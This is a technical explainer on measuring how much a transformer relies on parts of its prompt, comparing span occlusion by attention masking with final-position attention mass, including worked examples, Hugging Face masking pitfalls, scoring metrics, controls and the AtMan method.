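# Masking prompt spans and measuring final-position attention as causal evidence in transformers

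## How a transformer reads a prompt, and the two measurements

Span occlusion and attention mass are two ways to measure how much a language model relied on one part of its prompt, and both take little compute. Span occlusion hides a stretch of the prompt from the rest of the computation and measures how much the model's output changes. Attention mass adds up the attention from the prompt's last position to that stretch, without changing the computation. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks use both, and so do engineers who want to know which of a prompt's inputs reach the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in programs that fill a prompt template with inputs such as a user's query and a retrieved document. In calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output at all.

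Both measurements apply to the transformer, the architecture that, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. This section first explains how a transformer moves information, because what each measurement can show depends on it.

### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token of the input occupies a numbered position, from 1 to $n$. The model looks up a learned vector for the token at position $i$, its embedding $x_i^0$, and passes it through a stack of $L$ layers. Leaving out some normalization steps, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two additions to that vector:

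$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_i^{\ell} + \text{feedforward}_i^{\ell}$$

The feed-forward block is a small network that takes the vector at one position and returns an update for the same position. Each layer only adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the original embedding plus the updates from all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since a component can read what another component wrote many layers earlier.

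Every position has a residual stream of its own, and attention connects the streams. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the stream at each position, a head computes three vectors, the query, the key and the value. In the plain-word version of *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), the query stands for the information that a position seeks, the key for what a position has to offer, and the value for the content that gets passed along. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by taking their dot product, and turns the results into attention weights:

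$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

This operation, the softmax, makes each position's weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. The query and key vectors have length $d$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps their dot products from growing with $d$. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. When researchers write that position $i$ "attends to" or "reads" position $j$, they usually mean that $a_{ij}$ is noticeably above zero.

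Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values and output matrix determine what information it moves and how it writes that information to the destination. An attention weight reflects only the first of these.

The sum in the formula runs only over $j' \le i$, because a language model learns to predict each token from only the ones before it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) write this restriction, the causal mask, as a table of numbers $M_{ij}$ that the model adds to the scaled dot products before the softmax. The entry is 0 where position $i$ can attend to position $j$, and minus infinity where $j$ comes after $i$. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a masked position gets zero weight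 and adds nothing to the denominator.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, then applies another softmax. The result is the next-token distribution $p$, which gives the probability that each token comes next. The model doesn't use the last-layer vectors at other positions to predict this token, so the prompt can affect the prediction only through the final position's vector.

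### Why blocking attention can hide a span

In a standard transformer, information can move between positions only through attention. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the feed-forward network processes each position independently, while attention heads read the current position and all earlier ones. Geva and colleagues describe the attention blocks as "the only module that communicates information between positions". Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is learn pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

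Xu and colleagues make the point precise for a single head. A small change to the vector at an earlier position $s$ can alter what the head writes at a later position $t$ through either the value or the key at $s$. Both effects contain the attention weight $a_{ts}$ as a factor, so if that weight is zero, the change has no effect on the head's output at $t$. By chaining this result through the layers, they prove that, to first order (that is, for small changes), a span influences an output only along routes made of attention weights. They checked the proofs in Lean 4, a proof assistant.

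The qualifier "standard" matters because hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text from one position to the next. Xu and colleagues show that in one such layer, Mamba2, a token can change how quickly the summary of earlier text fades. This influence does not depend on how much any later position reads the token, so an attention mask cannot block it. Sliding-window layers, where each position reads only a limited stretch of recent text, don't cause this problem because they only set more of the attention weights to zero.

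A route can also have several steps. A token after the span can attend to the span in one layer, and the final position can attend to that token in a later layer. The intermediate token is called a relay token. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, describes early layers copying a question's content into the punctuation and answer instructions that follow it. Blocking only the final position's attention to the question therefore leaves much of the question's content available.

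To hide a span completely, the mask has to stop every later position from attending to it in every layer. The causal mask already stops earlier positions from attending to it. With the later positions blocked too, the final vector does not depend on which words the span contains, as long as the span's length stays the same.

### The two measurements in symbols

Let $S$ be the set of positions that the span occupies. Span occlusion sets $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every $j$ in $S$ and every $i$ after the end of $S$, in all heads and layers, and leaves the rest of the input as it was. One run of the model without this extra mask gives the ordinary distribution $p$. A second run with it gives $p_{\setminus S}$. The gap between the two is the measurement, and two scores for it are common. The log-probability drop follows one fixed output token $y$:

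$$\Delta_S(y) = \log p(y) - \log p_{\setminus S}(y)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, and is zero only when they are equal:

$$D_S = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\setminus S}(y)}$$

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) suppress attention to one sentence of a model's written-out reasoning in all layers and heads, then use the KL divergence to score the effect on each later sentence. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) applies a very similar mask as part of training a model. Both methods keep every token in the input and remove only the attention links to the chosen spans. Implementations differ, and some of the differences affect the result.

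Attention mass needs only the ordinary run. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it is the sum of the weights that the final position $n$ gives to the tokens of the span:

$$m^{\ell h}(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_{nj}^{\ell h}$$

In each head, the final position's attention to a span is a number between 0 and 1. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $L \times H$ such numbers for each span, and many users average them into one.

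Occlusion estimates the total effect of $S$ by comparing the output with and without it. This includes every route from the span to the output, including the relays. Attention mass measures the share of the final position's attention that goes to $S$ in the original run. It covers only the last step of the route to the output, and it does not measure the content read from the span. How much of the total effect this leaves out varies. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, Xu and colleagues found that direct reading by the positions that predict the output accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input. This is a large share, but it comes from one model and one kind of prompt.

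### One short prompt, measured both ways

Our example prompt is "Reply with one word. The spare key is in the drawer. The kitchen was painted in May. Where is the spare key? Answer:" It contains an instruction, a relevant sentence, an irrelevant sentence and a question. The final position is the colon. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "Drawer", "The" (the start of a full sentence) and "Kitchen". All the numbers in the table are invented. The logarithms are natural, and the attention mass is averaged over all heads and layers.

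| Span under test | "Drawer" with span hidden | "The" with span hidden | "Kitchen" with span hidden | Log-probability drop for "Drawer" | KL divergence | Attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary run) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Instruction | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Relevant sentence | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 3.40 | 2.93 | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

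For the instruction, the log-probability drop is $\log 0.90 - \log 0.30 = 1.10$. The KL divergence is $0.90 \log(0.90/0.30) + 0.08 \log(0.08/0.68) + 0.02 \log(0.02/0.02) = 0.82$. The remaining attention mass, 0.41, goes to the question and the word "Answer:".

Occlusion gives the relevant sentence the highest score. Without that sentence, the model lacks the information it needs and names the only room left in the prompt. Hiding the irrelevant sentence changes almost nothing, and the tiny negative drop means that "Drawer" became slightly more probable. Hiding the instruction also gives a substantial score, but the model has not lost the answer. It has become likely to begin "The spare key is in the drawer" instead of replying with one word. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives the same caution about its own attention-suppression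 scores, where a large value means that the predictions changed a lot, but not necessarily that the answer became less accurate.

Attention mass ranks the spans differently. The instruction comes first by a wide margin, perhaps only because it contains the prompt's first token, which often draws attention regardless of its content (an attention sink). The relevant and irrelevant sentences are nearly tied. This doesn't contradict the occlusion scores, because a span with a weight of 0.12 can contribute a value that determines the answer, while one with a weight of 0.38 may contribute very little. The words "spare key" in the question may also have absorbed information from "drawer" in an earlier layer, in which case some of the 0.41 that went to the question carried content from the relevant sentence.

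### What "coarse" means

Occlusion scores are causal evidence because they measure how the output moves when one part of the input is changed and the rest is held fixed. The evidence is coarse, since it shows that the span mattered but not which of its content mattered or by what internal steps. The 3.40 in the table could reflect the word "drawer" or the fact that the sentence mentions a key, and it does not show which heads carried the information or whether it travelled through the question. Activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from a run on another prompt, can reveal some of this. The result also applies only to the case tested. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks the final position from reading the instructions, demonstrations or test item a few layers at a time, and notes that the effect depends on the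 chosen prompt and layers. Attention mass involves no intervention, and Bogdan and colleagues say they turned to suppression partly because attention weights do not measure causality.

A score near zero needs even more care, because the usual reading of removal tests fails when the prompt contains the same information twice. Ferrando and colleagues state that reading: if removing a token leaves the prediction unchanged, the token had no influence. If the example also included "You will find the spare key in the drawer", hiding either sentence alone might leave "Drawer" at 0.90, even though the model depends on having one of them. Xu and colleagues prove the general case, in which removing interchangeable copies has an effect only when all of them are removed.

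*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* hides the steps where a model applies a carry in written-out addition. The model might still recover the carry from the step just before, where it has usually stated it, so the paper also hides the two steps together, and hides random pairs of steps for comparison.

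## How to hide a span and score the change

In practice, span occlusion comes down to four steps:

1. Run the full prompt and store the next-token distribution $p$.
2. Copy the causal mask. In the row of every position after the span, write minus infinity under each of the span's tokens. Use this table in every head and layer.
3. Run the same tokens again, with the same position numbers, and store $p_{\setminus S}$.
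4. Compare $p$ with $p_{\setminus S}$.

Tokens in the span can still attend to one another and to the text before them. This does not affect the output, because no later position attends to the span. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* also allows this attention in its training masks. Blocking it can make the run fail. If the span opens the prompt, its first token then has nothing to attend to, and the softmax divides zero by zero.

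### Where the blocked attention goes

Suppose that position $i$ gives the span an attention mass of $A$ in one head, so that its other weights add up to $1 - A$. The mask removes the span's terms from the softmax denominator and leaves the other terms alone. Each remaining weight becomes

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - A}$$

and the new weights add up to 1 again. In a head that gives the span 0.38, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/0.62, or about 1.61. The formula is exact in the first layer. In deeper layers the mask has already changed the vectors from which the head computes its queries and keys, so the weights can shift in other ways as well.

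A mask therefore removes the span's content and turns up everything else. Write $\bar{v}_S$ for the weighted average of the values that the head reads from the span, and $\bar{v}_R$ for the same average over the rest of the text. The head ordinarily collects $A\bar{v}_S + (1-A)\bar{v}_R$. With the mask it collects $\bar{v}_R$, which is a change of

$$A\,(\bar{v}_R - \bar{v}_S)$$

Even hiding a span with a large attention mass may hardly change the head's output if the span's values resemble the rest. An experimenter could instead set the span's weights to zero after the softmax. The output then changes by $-A\bar{v}_S$ and no other weight grows, but the weights add up to less than 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. Rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 50 when $A = 0.98$, which is one reason to leave the prompt's first token visible.

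### What the software does with the mask

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, accepts two kinds of mask. A padding mask has one entry per token and usually hides the blank tokens added to make short prompts as long as the longest one in a batch. A 4D mask has an entry for every pair of reading and read positions, so it can express the table in step 2 directly. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the library uses a 4D mask unchanged and doesn't build its own, so the table must include the causal restriction as well as the hidden span.

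The Hugging Face library adds a 4D floating-point mask to the attention scores, as it does with the causal mask, so 0.0 keeps a link between two positions and minus infinity removes it. Padding masks use 1 for "keep" and 0 for "hide", and Hugging Face lists using that convention in a 4D mask as a common mistake. Such a mask hides nothing, because adding 1 to a score only multiplies its exponential in the softmax by about 2.72, and adding 0 leaves it unchanged. Positions can then attend even to the tokens that come after them.

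The attention backend, the routine that computes attention, also limits which masks can be used. `sdpa` accepts true/false or decimal 4D masks, `eager` accepts only decimal ones, and `flash_attention_2` accepts neither. If a user registers a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the library applies no mask and raises no error. If only the span's part of the mask is missing, the masked and unmasked runs are identical and the score is zero, the same as for a span that has no effect on the model. To check that the span is hidden, the user can replace its words with others that have the same number of tokens and repeat the masked run. The output should stay the same, apart from rounding.

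Position numbers are easier to get wrong. They encode the order of a transformer's tokens, and some software computes them from the padding mask. PyTorch's *get_position_ids_from_padding_mask*, from a fine-tuning library, starts counting at the first real token, so it returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 for three padding tokens followed by five real ones. In at least one version of Hugging Face's Llama code, a direct call to the model numbers the tokens in order from 0 regardless of the mask. The `generate` function, which produces whole continuations, derives the numbers from the mask.

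Suppose an experimenter marks the fourth and fifth tokens of an eight-token prompt as padding and calls `generate`. The last three tokens get the position numbers 3, 4 and 5 instead of 5, 6 and 7. They cannot read the span, and they have the position numbers they would have without it, so their computation is the same as after deletion and the experimenter has unknowingly run a deletion test. Hugging Face's *4D masks support in Transformers* advises users of custom masks to supply position numbers themselves, and notes that some models need modification before they accept them.

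The last problem is the cache, where the library stores each token's keys and values to reuse them for later tokens. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that this is safe in ordinary use because later tokens never change the representation of a token the model has already processed. In an occlusion test, however, the tokens after the span attended to it during the ordinary run, so their cached keys and values already carry its content. A mask applied on top of that cache only stops new tokens from attending to the span directly. The experimenter can keep the cache up to the end of the span but has to recompute everything after it. If the test continues over several answer tokens, the mask must cover both cached and new tokens, and the span's entries must stay masked for each new token.

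### Masking, deleting, replacing and scaling

Masking competes with three other ways of weakening a span.

| Method | Position numbers after the span | Prompt length | What later tokens can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Unchanged, if the experimenter fixes them | Unchanged | The other words, with a gap in the numbering |
| Deletion | Lower by the length of the span | Shorter | The same words, with no gap |
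| Filler | Unchanged, if the filler has as many tokens | Unchanged, on the same condition | The other words and the filler |
| Scaling scores down | Unchanged | Unchanged | Everything, with less weight on the span |

Masking a span can break the grammar just as deleting it can, because both leave the same words visible to later tokens. With either method, hiding "is in the drawer" from the spare-key prompt leaves "The spare key. The kitchen was painted in May". Hiding whole sentences avoids most of this problem, although a later "it" or "therefore" may still lose what it refers to.

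If the experimenter deletes a span from the text and tokenizes the result again, the tokenizer may merge characters across the new join and change neighbouring tokens. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, had the same problem when joining questions to answers, and discarded every example in which the question's tokens changed. Deleting the span from the list of tokens instead of from the text avoids this problem.

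Replacing a span with filler preserves the prompt's length and token positions, but the model still processes the filler. A row of dots or a repeated "unknown" has some effect of its own, so the score measures the difference between the span and that particular filler. Padding tokens may not be neutral either. In TransformerLens, an interpretability library, *transformer_lens.utils* counts only tokens at the start or end of the input as padding, depending on the padding side, so the model will process a padding token in the middle of a prompt like any other token. A different but natural sentence is a better replacement. Activation patching also starts by comparing two natural prompts in this way.

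Scaling, the approach of a method called AtMan, weakens the span without removing it. Adding $\log c$ to the span's scores, with $c$ between 0 and 1, changes its attention mass from $A$ to

$$\frac{cA}{cA + 1 - A}$$

With $A = 0.12$ and $c = 0.5$, the mass falls to 0.064. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor is less predictable, because a score of −4 multiplied by 0.5 becomes −2, and the token then gets more attention. A partial reduction should disrupt the model less than complete removal, but the measured change depends on the size of reduction the experimenter chooses, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

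### Scores for the change

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that hiding a span lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.80 to 0.20. The log-probability drop is $\log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ nats, a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. The KL divergence is

$$0.80 \log\frac{0.80}{0.20} + 0.20 \log\frac{0.20}{0.80} = 1.109 - 0.277 = 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

Two other scores are common. The logit difference is the logit (the value before the final softmax) of one answer, $y$, minus that of a named rival, $y'$. It equals $\log p(y) - \log p(y')$, because both answers share the same softmax denominator. Here it falls by 2.77, from 1.39 to −1.39. The simplest score records only whether the most probable answer changed, and here it did.

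The next table adds three more invented cases, again with two possible answers.

| Probability of the original answer | Log-probability drop | Fall in logit difference | KL divergence | Top answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.20 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.19 | 0.14 | No |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 0.9999 → 0.999 | 0.0009 | 2.30 | 0.0007 | No |

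The yes/no score doesn't change for the large fall in the second row, but it does for the trivial one in the third. The fourth row shows that a continuous score can saturate too. The rival answer has become ten times as probable, yet the log-probability drop is below a thousandth of a nat. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* gives the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit as $1 - p$, which is almost zero for a confident prediction. The logit difference doesn't saturate in this way, but it depends only on the two named answers. If both lose half their probability to a third token, it stays the same, while the log-probability drop is 0.69.

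The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so a report of results should state the order. In the second row, it is 0.14 with the ordinary run first and 0.16 with the masked run first.

For answers of several tokens, the usual log-probability score feeds the model the fixed answer and adds up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Early tokens can make later ones easy to predict. If the answer is "Marie Curie", the model may predict "Curie" from "Marie" without the hidden span, so the drop in score comes almost entirely from the first token. Reporting the drop for each token shows this.

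Huang shows how much a yes/no score can miss. Huang removes attention heads from GPT-2 small, which has 144, but the scoring problem is the same for spans. On one task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. It got 99.5% of 200 examples right. It got none right on a second task, which used small addition problems.

Accuracy on the additions is already at its minimum, so removing a span cannot lower it. On the copying task, accuracy falls only when the removal makes another word the most likely. The average log-probability of the correct word on that task was −0.83 nats, a typical probability of about 0.44. The model was nearly always right but far from certain, so its confidence could drop a long way before accuracy changed. This is a good reason to use a continuous score even when the practical question is whether the answer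 changes.

### Controls

A log-probability drop of 0.4 means little on its own, because hiding almost any span of a prompt changes the output somewhat. The basic control is to hide random spans of the same length from the same prompt, none overlapping the span under test, and see how often they cause a drop at least as large.

Huang applies this idea to heads, picking the five whose removal lowered the log-probability most on 100 copying examples and then measuring the effect of removing them on 100 others. The mean drop on the new examples was 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Sets of five random heads averaged 0.029, and random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, excluding those heads, averaged 0.051. In 1,000 draws of each kind, no set produced as large a drop as the chosen five.

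The study then tested whether the effect was specific to copying. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.139 nats more than on addition. About 8% of random sets of heads had at least as large a gap ($p = 0.078$), and in a larger run with 500 examples the gap shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, heads chosen the same way passed this test. So in GPT-2 the heads clearly affect the copying output, but part of the effect may be general damage. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly disturb almost any task.

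For spans, the equivalent of the addition task is to hide the same span while the model answers a question that does not need it. If the drop is just as large, the span's content probably did not cause it.

Huang also found an error in existing code meant to zero out single attention heads. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one output matrix, which mixes them. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after this multiplication, when no slice belongs to a single head. The correct version sets the slice to zero before the multiplication. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking. Masking code needs the same two tests as Huang's own code, which check that the intervention changes only the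 requested slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

Held-out testing has to be adapted for spans, because prompts share the same heads but usually not the same spans. An experimenter who tries ten spans in one prompt and reports the largest drop has selected partly for noise. Where prompts follow a template, the experimenter can choose a slot, such as the second retrieved document, on one set of prompts and report its effect on another. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, as Huang does with examples, because measurements from the same prompt are not independent. Short prompts also limit the random-span test. If only 19 other spans are available, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/20, so the comparison has to pool many prompts.

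Length is a weak basis for matching. By the rescaling formula, hiding a stretch that receives little attention barely changes the other weights, and a random stretch will often be of this kind. A span that plays the same grammatical role and draws similar attention, but is irrelevant to the answer, makes a stricter control. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, built a control of this type for individual attention links. One of their questions asks whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, with "either" as the third option. The score is

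$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

which extends the logit difference to three options. They compared 847 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair names the identity that a cultural benchmark associates with the item, and the other replaces it with an unrelated identity. The average difference in $S$ is what they call binding strength.

They used attention to select two or three heads per model, then blocked the related identity's attention to the item in those heads by setting the scores to minus infinity. Binding strength fell by 9 to 23% across eight models. As a control, they blocked the unrelated identity's attention to the same item in the same heads. Binding strength did not fall significantly in any model, and it rose by 5 to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models. They also blocked the related identity's attention to the item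 in random heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. The average change stayed within 0.2%, and none of the 400 trials matched the effect of blocking the chosen heads.

The matched links are the more informative control, because a random head may hardly attend to the item, and blocking its link would then remove almost nothing. The 5 to 6% rise also shows that this control is not perfectly neutral, so an effect of that size would be hard to interpret without it.

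Floro and Benedetto also varied the contribution from zero to three times its normal level. In four of the eight models, binding strength rose steadily as the contribution increased. In both Llama models, it dropped substantially at the highest setting. They acknowledge a circularity, since they selected the heads using the same distinction between related and unrelated identities that they later tested. They also treat the 9 to 23% as a lower bound, because later layers can partly compensate for what an intervention removes. The same compensation can lower an occlusion score.

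### The out-of-distribution objection

Language models normally train on text in which every token can attend to the tokens before it, up to the limits of the architecture. An occlusion test hides a sentence from later tokens, which leaves a gap in the position numbers they can attend to. If the output changes, part of the change may come from this unfamiliar condition rather than from losing the sentence's content. Researchers call distortion caused by the removal method "missingness bias". Huang concedes that setting a head's contribution to exactly zero has the same problem, because it produces an activation that never occurred in training. A natural check would be to replace the contribution with its average or with one from another input, but Huang did not run it.

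One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with parts removed, so that gaps are no longer unusual, and then measure. But the retrained model may learn to find the same information elsewhere, in which case its score would show how well a model performs without the span rather than how much the original model relied on it. A milder version mixes masked and complete inputs during training, so that neither is unusual during testing.

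*What Shared Prefixes Hide* suggests that training with masked spans is at least practical. Its method hides a fifth of a small model's reasoning tokens during updates, in one to eight unbroken spans. The model averaged 32.78% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.27% for a model trained the same way without hiding. But all the tests used complete inputs, so the results don't show whether occlusion scores from such a model are more reliable.

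Masking disturbs the input less than deletion does, as its defenders point out, because it keeps the prompt's length and the position of every other token. But it can also produce a prompt that is less familiar to the model. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves a shorter text of a kind that could have appeared in training, while masking the same sentence leaves an arrangement that almost certainly did not.

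Masking a span can give a different output from deleting it, as a small example on a user forum shows. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi gave GPT-2 the words "Hello, my dog is cute", and the model continued with a normal sentence about a puppy. With four masked filler tokens in front, it repeated "hello" over and over. A reply traced the difference to the position numbers, which had moved up by four. The run without filler amounts to deleting a four-token span at the start of the prompt. This is one prompt on an old model, and GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position number. Llama's attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, so moving all the visible text by the same amount should matter much less there. Such models need testing with a masked span in the middle of the prompt, which leaves a gap between the visible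 tokens on either side.

Evidence on the other side is indirect. Floro and Benedetto's random-head trials show that blocking links need not disturb the output much, but they blocked only a few links in two or three heads, whereas span occlusion changes every head in every layer. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* compares hiding tokens in spans with hiding the same share singly. Scattering the hidden tokens sharply reduced accuracy and made training unstable, but letting the next few positions read each hidden token restored much of the accuracy. This suggests that the worst disturbance comes from cutting tokens off from their immediate neighbours, which unbroken spans do less often. However, the experiment concerned training and didn't compare masking with deletion. Letting nearby tokens read the span would also spoil an occlusion test, because those tokens would become relay tokens.

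The claim that masking is gentler than deletion rests mostly on what masking keeps fixed, with little direct evidence about how models respond. An experimenter can limit the disturbance from the gap that masking leaves in the position numbering by also masking a matched irrelevant span and subtracting its score. This removes the shared part of the disturbance only if the two gaps affect the model about equally. Repeating the test with deletion is a second check, because deletion leaves no gap. If the two methods rank the spans differently, the ranking depends partly on how the experimenter removed the text.

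## Experiments that hide a span from the whole model

Researchers hid parts of an input from neural networks before transformers existed. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability that an image classifier gave to the correct label at each position of the square. Where the probability collapsed, the square was covering something the classifier relied on. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language by erasing words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units inside the network. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a model's decision. Leave-one-out, a simpler test, removes one piece at a time and puts it back before removing the next. It needs no search,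 but its results can be badly wrong when pieces of the input overlap or depend on one another.

### Turning each token down

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) applies leave-one-out inside the attention layers of generative transformers. To test a token, its method (AtMan) multiplies every attention score towards that token by $1 - f$, in all heads and layers. The paper sets $f$ to 0.9, so a tenth of each score remains. The token's relevance is the resulting increase in the cross-entropy of a fixed target continuation (its negative log-probability, averaged over its tokens). This is a log-probability drop, but from weakening the token rather than hiding it. A prompt of $n$ tokens requires $n$ extra model runs.

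Their example is the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target. In the ordinary run, the target's cross-entropy is 1.72, a probability of 0.18. Suppressing "burgers" produces the highest score of any token, 14.2. It is unclear from the paper whether this is the new cross-entropy or the increase, but either way the probability of "fries" falls below one in a million. That seems very low for a sentence that still says Ben likes to eat something, so part of the score may come from disturbing the model rather than from losing the word.

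Multiplying a score by 0.1 pulls it towards zero, which strengthens tokens with negative scores. For example, a score of −4 becomes −0.4, which multiplies its exponential by about 37.

Zero isn't even a meaningful point on this scale. Adding the same number to all of a position's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, because the addition cancels in the softmax, but it changes what the multiplication does. Suppose that a head reads only two tokens, A and B, and that we suppress A:

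| Scores of A and B | A's weight before | A's score after × 0.1 | A's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| −1 and −3 | 0.88 | −0.1 | 0.95 |

The head works identically in all three rows before the test. AtMan then almost removes A in the first row but strengthens it in the last. The practical effect depends on how often a model's heads produce negative scores.

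Adding a constant to the token's score, as in the scaling formula with $\log c$, avoids the problem. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how vision-language models count, treats amplification, suppression and full masking as cases of this operation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text by multiplying the exponential by $1 - w$, so that $w = 0$ keeps the token and $w = 1$ masks it completely. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried an additive version. On images, it did slightly better than multiplication at suppressing single tokens and slightly worse at suppressing groups of similar ones.

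For text, Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that marks where each answer appears in a paragraph. Their precision score is the share of all relevance that falls on the marked tokens. AtMan scored 73.7%, compared with 72.7% for a method that combines attention with gradients and about 50% for two general gradient methods. On OpenImages, where annotators had outlined the objects in photographs, AtMan scored 65.5% and the best gradient method 60.5%.

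AtMan's lead of one percentage point on text is small. Its memory use was the stronger argument for it in 2023, since it needed little more memory than an ordinary run, while the gradient methods needed more than twice as much. The precision scores also measure agreement with human labels, which can differ from what the model used, so a method could do well on SQuAD by picking out text that looks like an answer.

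The paper reports that partial suppression worked better than full masking, but the evidence has little bearing on sentences in a prompt. It comes from a parameter sweep on a sample of OpenImages, scored against object outlines. The masked condition hid single image tokens, while the best setting weakened whole groups of similar ones, so the comparison changed both the strength of suppression and the number of tokens suppressed. The paper also describes the masked condition as a multiplication, but even multiplying a score by zero leaves the token some weight after the softmax, because the exponential of zero is 1.

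Deiseroth and colleagues argue that their method avoids the unfamiliar inputs that removal creates, because it leaves the value vectors unchanged. But interventions on attention can still cause this problem. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that zeroing attention put 51–79% of news texts out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but at most about 5% for a fine-tuned one.

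AtMan also works on whole spans. Deiseroth and colleagues split an employment contract of around 500 tokens at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and", then weakened each piece as a unit. For questions such as the hourly pay or the contract date, the right passages scored highest. These are a few illustrations rather than a benchmark, but they are close to the span test an engineer would want to run.

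### When spans overlap or depend on each other

Suppose two spans, A and B, together raise the log-probability of an answer by 3 nats. In one prompt, both spans state the same fact, like the duplicated spare-key sentence. Hiding either span alone leaves the log-probability unchanged, but hiding both lowers it by 3 nats.

In another prompt, A reads "The parcel is in Anna's locker" and B reads "Anna's locker is number 12". The model must give the number of the locker with the parcel. It needs both sentences, so hiding either one lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 3 nats. Hiding both also lowers it by 3 nats, because neither sentence helps without the other.

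The drops from hiding each span alone add up to 0 nats in the first prompt and 6 in the second, although hiding both spans together causes a drop of 3 nats in each prompt. The zeros are the more dangerous error because an engineer who deletes every span with a drop of zero would delete both copies of the fact and lose the answer.

Masking the two spans together exposes both errors. The spans overlap if the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops, and they depend on each other if it is smaller. It is hard to know which spans to mask together. A text of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a fact that appears in three sentences, because masking any two leaves the third visible.

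AtMan groups tokens by similarity. In images, one object covers many patches, so the model can still recognize a panda when one patch is missing. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore compute the cosine similarity $s$ between the tokens' vectors at the embedding layer. When AtMan suppresses a token, it also suppresses every token whose similarity to it is at least 0.7, multiplying that token's scores by $1 - fs$. With $f = 0.9$, a token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its score. On OpenImages, this improved both precision and recall over suppressing single tokens.

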